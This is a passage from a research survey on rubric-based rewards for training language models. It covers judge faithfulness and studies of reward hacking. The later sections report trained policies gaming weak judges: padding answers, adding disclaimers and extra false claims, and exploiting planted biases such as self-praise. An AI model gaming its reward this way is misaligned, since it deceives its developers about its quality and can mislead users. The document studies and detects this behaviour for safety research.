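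The loss may matter less if the weights had little effect. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. They consider the weights' effect minimal. In that experiment, at least, the choice of criteria mattered more than how they were weighted.

Implicit aggregation remains in use. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) adopts it to avoid a separate judge call for every criterion.

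### Vetoes and gates

A developer who wants one criterion to override the others can use a gate, which multiplies the rest of the reward by 1 if the response passes and by 0 if it fails. If the bicarbonate rubric treated the dose recommendation as a gate, the answer without a dose would score 0, as the definition of "essential" implies, instead of 0.81.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto of this kind to train a model that answers questions about images. A response earns partial credit for meeting positive criteria, according to their weights, and separate credit for a correct final answer. A confirmed pitfall, such as a common hallucination about the image, cancels both, so even a response with the right answer earns nothing. The veto clearly gives avoiding these errors priority over answering correctly.

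Tian and colleagues also stay closer to the written weights than ordinary GRPO does. They standardise the verdicts on each criterion separately, then multiply by its written share, so a minor criterion stays minor even when it is the only one that varies. If only the short list varied in the medical example, and one answer in four lacked it, the criterion would contribute −1.73 × 1/9, or about −0.19, to that answer's advantage, instead of the −1.73 it would contribute under ordinary GRPO. A criterion with unanimous verdicts still contributes nothing.

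The judge's mistakes do more damage with vetoes, because a wrong veto removes all of a response's credit, while a wrong verdict under a weighted sum removes only that criterion's share of the points. In *V-Rubrics*, the judge checks the response against the text of each criterion without seeing the image. If Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the criteria, misread a chart and listed the correct value as a pitfall, the judge could not detect the error, and accurate responses would lose all their credit.

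In ordinary GRPO, a gate also affects the other answers in the group. Three answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22 on their own. Adding a fourth answer, whose reward the gate sets to 0, changes these to +0.85, +0.57 and +0.28, and the fourth gets −1.70. The update now makes even the weakest of the three acceptable answers more likely, and most of the signal goes toward avoiding the forbidden fault. That is probably what the developer wants while the fault is common. But if every answer in the group has the fault, all the rewards and advantages are 0, so the policy learns nothing from the gate on prompts where it always breaks the rule.

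## How faithfully do language-model judges apply rubric text?

A judge is faithful to a rubric to the degree that its verdicts follow only from the rubric's text. The reward is computed from these verdicts using weights and formulas, so it can't reflect the written criteria better than the judge applies them. Most tests of faithfulness use fixed responses, so that no policy can adapt to the judge.

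A faithful verdict should stay the same when the grading task changes but the criterion's meaning doesn't, such as when the criterion moves from third to fifth in the list. It should also change when an edit to the response removes what the criterion requires. Testing only one of these conditions can mislead, because a judge that passed everything would meet the first and fail the second.

### Agreement with people

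Researchers usually check a judge against human verdicts, but a judge can match people without following the rubric. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them that often without reading the criteria.

Current judges don't always beat shortcuts of this kind. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human labels on samples from seven benchmarks. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, constant ratings matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the best judge matched it 54.6% of the time. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, a baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68.1% of the time. No judge did significantly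 better, so a judge could have scored about as well just by recognising ChatGPT's style.

A judge's agreement with people can also fall because the judge follows the rubric text more faithfully than they do. Suppose a criterion requires the dose "in milligrams", and an answer gives the right number without a unit. A physician may pass the answer because the unit is obvious, while a judge that reads the criterion literally fails it.

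Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing responses for which the correct verdict is certain. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims. Each answer contained a random selection of its claims, and Zhu replaced most of the missing ones with sentences that asserted something else on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong on the 180 answers for which its output was usable. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a judge with a low average error rate can still apply a few lines badly.

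Statistics that can be computed without knowing the correct verdicts can't replace this kind of test. Zhu computed a common reliability coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. A developer would have been wrong to blame the judge for the 0.52, because a perfect judge would have got the same figure.

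### Does the overall verdict follow from the criteria?

With implicit aggregation, the judge also decides how the criteria combine. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how well a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the individual criteria, a property they call schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. For each query, the judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same call.

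Let o_i be the overall verdict in comparison i and f_ij the score on criterion j. Feuer and colleagues fitted the regression

o_i = β_0 + Σ β_j f_ij + ε_i

along with a version that adds squares and products of the criterion scores. The better of the two fits gives R², the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain. An explicit formula would give an R² of 1 by construction.

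| Judge | R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not describe current judges. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a follow-up paper, applies the same measure to the same four models, so it adds no evidence about newer ones.

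A low R² is also ambiguous because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that put correctness first for a proof and style first for a poem would have followed this instruction, but no single set of coefficients could describe its verdicts. Some of the unexplained variation may therefore come from judges following the prompt. This explanation is less convincing for conciseness, which the judges scored as a distinct quality but gave little weight in the overall verdict.

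A high R² can mislead too, because the judge's overall impression may have produced the criterion scores. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this criteria entanglement. A judge with several criteria tends to give them similar scores, much as a teacher who likes an essay may give it a higher mark for spelling. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is legitimate, since good responses are often both correct and complete. To measure the halo effect alone, researchers would need responses designed to be strong on one criterion and weak on another.

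Li and colleagues also describe a criteria loophole bias, in which a judge given a rubric misses qualities that the rubric doesn't list but that the judge might have noticed without it. Such a judge is applying the rubric faithfully, and the fault is in the rubric. But the study's results suggest that the rubric often made little difference. Li and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of responses with a known human preference, and adding a machine-written rubric changed the models' accuracy by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points. Either the rubrics mostly repeated standards that the judges already had, or the judges mostly ignored them.

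### Changing the rubric but not its meaning

If a judge follows the descriptions in a graded scale, the number attached to each description shouldn't matter. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent" while every description stayed the same. They converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting from 6) and counted how often the results matched the original scores.

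Judges also vary when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the original scale twice to get a baseline. The deficit due to reversal is

Δ = A_floor − A_flip

where A_floor is the share of items that get the same score in both ordinary runs, and A_flip is the share that get the same score before and after reversal. On a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 looked equally good after reversal, with matches of 80.8% and 81.9%. But Gemma had reproduced 97.7% of its own scores in the ordinary rerun, and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore cost Gemma about 17 points and GPT-5.4 about 4.

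The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 pairings of seven judges with five benchmarks, and zero in the other. In 30 pairings it exceeded 0.02, the threshold Kim and colleagues chose for a violation. The largest deficit, 0.333, was Gemma's on a ten-point scale, where exact matches are harder to achieve.

The numbers clearly influence the verdicts, but this doesn't establish that the ordinary scores are wrong. Higher is better on almost every rating scale a model has seen, so a judge could apply the usual scale faithfully and make errors only on the reversed one, where 1 is best. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the two scales, which makes the result depend less on either direction and did not reduce agreement with people.

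More ordinary changes of scale can also matter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 17% of judge designs differed from human toxicity ratings by a medium or large effect on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 73% on a scale from −3 to 3, which has the same number of levels. For sentiment ratings, the share was 20% on both scales, perhaps because sentiment, unlike toxicity, has a natural negative end.

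A judge's verdict on a yes-or-no criterion can shift with the other criteria it grades in the same call. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent call this rubric interference in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Their four tests compare verdicts when a criterion is graded alone or in a full list, in a small list or a larger one, in one order or another, and with or without criteria from unrelated conversations.

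On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of criteria the same verdict whether it judged them alone or in the full list, but every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. If nine verdicts each had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all nine would do so 34% of the time, so the changes seem to be spread thinly over many criteria. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, every verdict stayed the same in only 8% of conversations. Random variation can't explain these changes, since each model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it repeated an identical task.

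A developer who grades all the criteria in one call to save money may therefore reward different answers from one who grades each criterion separately, even with the same rubric and judge. Interference between criteria can also stop a criterion from affecting which answers in a group are rewarded, if the other criteria lead the judge to mark it "met" for every rollout in that group.

The researchers reduced interference by training each judge to give the same verdicts when grading criteria together as it gives when grading each one alone. On a set of scientific questions, the share of samples on which Qwen3-8B kept every verdict rose from 22% to 59%. The training made no difference for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. It also can't correct a verdict that is wrong in isolation, because it uses the isolated verdicts as the standard.

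### Changing what the verdict should depend on

A judge that ignored the response could pass all of those tests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by training a classifier to predict verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response. The classifier did better than chance on HealthBench and on a set of research questions, and some of its scores exceeded 0.8 even after the researchers corrected for the imbalance between passes and failures.

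This is weak evidence against the judge, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Nearly every answer about chest pain will advise seeking help, while few will give a drug dose per kilogram of body weight. Even a perfectly faithful judge would mark the first criterion as met more often than the second, and a classifier could learn to predict this from the wording of the criteria.

Bagaria and colleagues acknowledged this and ran two further tests. In the first, a model wrote a pair of responses for each of about 500 conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict as expected in 37.7% of the pairs. In the second, a model rewrote the criterion to reverse its meaning while the response stayed the same. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

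The second test may be unfair to the judge, because a faithful judge has to flip its verdict only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one. If "recommends urgent care" becomes "advises against urgent care", a response that never mentions urgent care fails both versions, so the verdict shouldn't flip. In the first test, the small model that wrote the responses may not always have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked the material. Even so, 37.7% is very low. Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Zhu's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that a better judge responds much more reliably to what an answer contains.

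### When the text leaves the answer open

These tests assume that each criterion has one correct reading. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an open texture. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but its words alone don't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car, so whoever applies the rule has to use discretion. The same is true of rubrics. "Warns of serious side effects" clearly covers liver failure, but whether it covers drowsiness may depend on whether the patient drives a lorry.

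Courts narrow their discretion by asking what a rule is for, reading it together with the provisions around it, and following earlier decisions. A judge model that grades one criterion per call is given neither the neighbouring criteria nor its own earlier verdicts. Interference between criteria may therefore not always be an error. If the next criterion on the list is "mentions drowsiness", there is good reason to think "serious side effects" means something else, and a judge that changes its verdict accordingly is reading the rubric as a lawyer would. This reasoning does not justify a verdict that changes because of criteria from an unrelated conversation.

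*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen in an open case. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination, each with the question, the model answer and the official grading regulation. Under the regulation, an answer with a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good.

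Three of the essays reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but never cited the section with the decisive exception for third parties acting in good faith. The regulation doesn't specify whether this omission makes the reasoning unusable. One examiner thought it did and gave the essays 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two gave them between 6 and 8. On the remaining twelve essays, the examiners agreed with one another almost as well as three leading models did.

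The models didn't divide as the examiners did. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 models had average scores between 5 and 8, three fell in the gap between the two readings, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.33, came near the strict examiner. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models converged on the majority reading. That slightly overstates the result, because on one of the three essays the leading models called the reasoning "acceptable", a category between the two chosen by the examiners. The finding also rests on three essays and one strict examiner, who may not represent a wider school of thought.

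The example still shows why agreement between judges can't establish that they read a rule correctly. The regulation allowed both readings and didn't settle which was right. The examiners chose based on training and experience, and the models presumably relied on whatever their own training had taught them about leniency. Two of the three examiners were lenient, so a developer who picked the judge that agreed best with them would have picked a lenient one, and a choice between two legal standards would have looked like a technical matter. If the regulation's drafters had wanted the strict standard, the high agreement among the models would have concealed the mistake.

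### Conventions that nobody wrote down

The Thai examiners graded without conferring first. Raters who train together often develop shared conventions for cases the rubric leaves open, and a judge given only the rubric doesn't learn them. In the study of Arabic described earlier, Abdoli and colleagues attributed the gap between models and native speakers to such implicit criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a pattern that would fit this explanation. On all seven of their datasets with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The gap in scores was widest on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Human raters placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of the three language-model judges placed more than 4.2% there. The judges' scores matched the human label exactly between 14% and 30% of the time, whereas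 a human rater matched the other raters 51.4% of the time.

The grammar scale describes its top level as native-like. A judge that applies this literally will almost never give a learner the top score, whereas trained raters may have read it as the best writing expected of a learner. If so, the judges followed the text more faithfully than the raters did, and agreed poorly with them because the scale didn't state the raters' interpretation.

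Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory, since they arrived at it by inspecting the errors afterwards. Similar training data or a general reluctance to award top marks could produce the same pattern, and their data can't separate these causes. One result from another model they tested, the Decider, counts against the account. The Decider returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. Given the same descriptions, one version of it matched the labels on ELLIPSE 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the raters matched one another. It may have learned human rating habits from the several hundred thousand labelled examples it was trained on, but its result remains unexplained.

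As a direct test, the researchers propose giving the same descriptions to people with no training as raters. If these people also scored the essays too low, the text would be at fault, but if they scored them as the trained raters did, the judges would be. The researchers also suggest adding sample essays for each level to the judges' instructions.

### Do a judge's reasons show what moved its verdict?

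Judges usually write a short explanation with each verdict, but it may not show an auditor how the judge read the criterion. The explanation may fail to support the verdict, or it may support the verdict without describing what led to it.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check for the first failing. The model reads the response, the criterion, and the judge's critique and verdict, then decides whether the critique logically supports the verdict. This would catch a judge that writes "the answer omits the dose" and then marks the dose as given. It can't detect when a critique gives a plausible reason that played no part in the verdict, and the auditing model can also make mistakes.

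To find out what caused a verdict, researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the verdict changes, as the interference tests do. If shuffling the list of criteria flips a verdict, their order was one of its causes, and an explanation that discusses only the response is incomplete, however sensible it sounds. The same is true when making "excellent" a 1 instead of a 5 changes the score.

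Schematic adherence is also relevant because criterion scores are a kind of stated reason. GPT-4o-mini's five scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its overall verdicts. DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, without extended reasoning, accounted for about a tenth, so a reader would have learned very little from them about why it preferred one response.

The position of an explanation also matters, because a language model generates text in order and a reason can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first. But a reason written first isn't necessarily better evidence that the judge read the rubric faithfully. In the interference study, the judges analysed each criterion before deciding, and the researchers' remedy corrects that analysis because they think the other criteria had already distorted it.

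A model's explanation of its score may be accurate and still leave out the deciding step. In the Thai study, three leading models each justified their scores for the three disputed essays, and all nine justifications mentioned the missing section. The strict examiner had noticed the same omission and disagreed with the models only about whether it left the reasoning acceptable or unusable. The justifications don't explain why the models considered the reasoning acceptable.

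### Attempts to make judges more faithful

The most common remedy is to use smaller criteria. Chen and colleagues define an atomic criterion as a minimal yes-or-no proposition, so the judge decides only whether a response has a feature, not how much of it. This removes the numbered scale and the problem that Kim and colleagues found with it. Smaller criteria can also settle in advance questions that the rubric would otherwise leave to the judge. If the Thai regulation had included the line "an answer that omits a decisive section earns at most 1 point", the lenient examiners would have had to give the same marks as the strict ones.

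But an author can only settle the cases that come to mind, and "decisive" would soon need its own definition. Splitting criteria also makes the list longer, which makes interference more likely if the judge grades them together and grading more expensive if it grades them separately. Small criteria can also be hard to check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research and coding agents and found substantial noise in their verdicts on fine-grained criteria, even among leading models. Grading criteria in batches saved effort but reduced accuracy.

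Stronger judges help with some of these problems. GPT-5.4 had a smaller reversal deficit than the older GPT-4o-mini on all five of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks. Size alone wasn't enough, since the Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters did worse than the one with 27 billion on four of the five. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a more expensive model from each company. The cheaper judges repeated 96.0% of the errors that Jev, another model that returns only probabilities, had made most confidently, and the expensive judges repeated 94.8%. If the errors were independent, the judges would have repeated about half. Two of the expensive models were older than their cheaper counterparts, so this isn't a clean test of capability. An "error" here means a disagreement with the human label. If the labels depend on conventions missing from the text, a more capable judge can't recover those conventions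 by reading it.

Another approach requires the judge to cite evidence. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage system called RULERS. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which the system reuses unchanged for every response. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages from the response, and a program checks the citations against the text where it can. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results into scores on the human scale.

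With GPT-4o as the judge, RULERS reached an agreement of 0.71 with human scores on a set of argumentative essays, compared with 0.44 for asking the model for a score directly. The measure corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. RULERS did better than the alternatives in most settings, but not on summaries when a Llama model was the judge.

The first two stages make a judge easier to audit. The locked checklist fixes one interpretation that anyone can inspect, and the citation check exposes invented quotations, though a genuine quotation may still fail to support the verdict. The third stage improves agreement with human raters, but if those raters follow unwritten conventions, the fitted model learns them from the 200 examples, and the final score then depends on something that isn't in the rubric. Hong and colleagues report that calibration can't account for the whole gain. Still,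 for readers to know the standard, a developer who used such a system in training would have to publish the examples or the fitted model along with the rubric.

The last common remedy is a panel of judges. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best member. In the study of agents, majority voting helped consistently, but with diminishing gains as the number of votes grew. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges disagree 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, so a panel drawn from one family has fewer independent opinions than judges.

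Voting removes random mistakes, which helps when the text determines the answer. It helps much less when the text allows several readings, because judges that share a reading will outvote any that don't. The 26 models in the Thai study gave little sign that the regulation had left anything undecided. The gap became clear only when three human examiners disagreed.

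## What does training against a rubric reward beyond its text?

Tests on fixed responses measure a judge's mistakes before any policy has trained on its scores. During training, each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that scored well by mistake, so a rare error can become common.

Training against a rubric can reward something other than what the text describes because the judge gives credit that the text doesn't support, or because the text leaves out something its author wanted. A better judge gives less unearned credit but can't add a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately in a study published in May 2026.

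### Scale AI's experiment

The four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Two used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a machine-generated collection. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged the other.

Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and a reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers. Its grades did not affect training. The panel used the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from differences in their verdicts.

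The researchers chose the two training judges by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers. The table gives percentages of all verdicts. A wrong pass is a criterion that the candidate passed and the panel's majority failed.

| Candidate | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | Wrong passes: medicine | Wrong passes: science | Wrong fails: medicine | Wrong fails: science |
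|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All five candidates made more wrong passes than wrong fails. In training, a wrong pass makes a deficient answer more likely, while a wrong fail mostly slows the learning of a good one. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in this experiment, as their training judge.

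### When the judge credits what the text does not

In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the judge's own scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. To track the difference, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate for each checkpoint t:

E(t) = Σ w N J / Σ w N

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion at this checkpoint but failed it at the previous one, and J is 1 if all three panel members fail it. The rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects. If the training judge newly passes criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members fail only the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%.

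In medicine, the rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge, with no upward trend. The pattern was similar in the science runs, where the rate rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and ranged from 19% to 28% under the strong one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a larger policy didn't avoid the problem.

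The starting rate of 39% is compatible with the table, where wrong passes are only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts, because the untrained policy met only about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. If GPT-4o-mini passed 10.3% wrongly and failed 6.8% wrongly, it passed about 33% in total, so nearly a third of its passes were wrong before training began. The agreement figure of 82.9% doesn't show this because it includes all the criteria that the answers plainly failed.

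The rise also needs careful reading, because the rate measures what new credit consists of, not how much there is. Once the policy has learned the criteria it can meet properly, false credit makes up more of what is left, even if its amount stays the same. HealthBench provides an outside check. Under the weak judge, the policy's score there rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. (Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list imply about 19%.)

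The wrong credits fell into three kinds of failure, illustrated here with invented examples about a new medicine. In 36.0% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. For instance, a criterion might require the answer to name a side effect and explain when to stop taking the medicine, and the judge passes an answer that only names the side effect. In 34.6%, the judge treated something implicit as explicit. If the criterion requires a warning not to combine the medicine with alcohol, the judge might pass an answer that only recommends "sensible habits during treatment". In the other 29.4%, the judge checked at the wrong level of detail, such as accepting advice to have regular check-ups when the criterion calls for a liver function test.

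Each kind of failure effectively changes what the criterion requires. A response can earn credit by meeting only one of several joint requirements, by hinting at something it should state, or by mentioning a topic without making the specific claim required. To understand what the weak-judge runs rewarded, one has to read the rubrics with those changes in mind.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in how models check rubrics. Their method may also have contributed to the similarity. They told GPT-5.4 to describe each failure without mentioning its subject, and a smaller model then sorted the descriptions into a fixed set of categories, which would tend to make different judges' mistakes look alike.

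### When the text leaves something out

To examine the omission problem, the panel of three models compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained under the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric but lost without it.

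Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The decline in factual correctness amounts to roughly one more false claim per answer, since the panel's scale gives a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. Overall quality fell more when the training judge was weaker. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

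The content of the rubrics plausibly explains this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something (presence criteria) carry 90.2% of the weight, and those that require it to avoid something or be free of errors (absence criteria) carry 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

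Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. They hold 8.4% of the written weight but supplied more than a fifth of the total gain, calculated by multiplying each category's weight by its improvement. A policy can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer, but it needs medical knowledge to state the right dose. A criterion's effect on the policy therefore depends on how easy it is to satisfy as well as on its weight.

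This part of the study is correlational. Across checkpoints, answers to the same prompt that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). The simplest reading is that longer answers contain more errors because they make more claims. The study didn't include a second policy trained on rubrics with more weight on absence, so it can't establish that the imbalance caused the decline.

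On HealthBench conversations, the same trained policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. A difference between the prompts is a more likely cause of this smaller loss than the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller loss to that balance, but it can't be the cause because HealthBench's rubrics weren't used to train this policy or to produce the ratings without a rubric.

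A controlled experiment on a narrower task gives better evidence that one-sided rewards cause padding. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. The model had to cite the features responsible, such as the user's role or the tool involved. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards citing those features and leaving out the rest.

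Training on the true score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. When the reward checked only whether the model cited the features that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones, the reward reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. When the reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, it reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One answer late in that training cited eight features when three were responsible.

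These rewards came from programs, not written rubrics, and the size of the damage varied between replications. A language-model judge in the same study caused no damage. The experiment still has an advantage over Scale AI's comparison because the researchers changed only the reward. A rubric with 90% of its weight on presence resembles the reward that ignored extra features.

### How far to trust the panel

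The exploitation rates are valid only if the panel's verdicts are better than the training judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on about 3,200 verdicts by experts in each domain, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and fails (here out of 100). Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so it appears to be a worse judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members.

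If the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B passed, the experts might therefore agree with either one. The 15% to 21% rates under the strong judge may include many cases where the training judge was right. Mahmoud and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but that assumes the three models don't share a tendency to be too strict. The experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so their verdicts don't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained against a judge.

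Judges rating answers without a rubric also follow written instructions, which define the five qualities, emphasize factual correctness, and call for scoring a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained and untrained models differ in much this way, so some of the 78.4% preference may come from this instruction. A user who wanted every possible cause of a symptom might prefer the longer answer, and because a machine wrote the rubrics, there is no record of an author's intentions to settle which answer is better. But few developers would want more false medical claims, and the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding them.

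### Biases planted on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to say which of them a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting one known bias at a time. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

R = R_clean + 0.5 b

where R_clean is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if a second judge detects a particular feature in the answer. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout. The rubric doesn't mention the bonus, so a reader of the text would have no sign of it.

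The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were the runs with blessings on VerInstruct and with the layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were so rare in the policy's answers that training had little to reinforce.

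To explain why some biases emerged sooner than others, the researchers calculated an odds ratio for each feature over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, where success means a clean score above 0.5. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

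| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the features that most often accompanied good answers emerged first, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including incidental features. Six runs can't rule out other explanations, since the features also differ in how common they are.

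After its onset, a bias seems to have spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The layout on VerInstruct spread much more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. A larger bonus made the policy find the layout sooner, but the layout's frequency still took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

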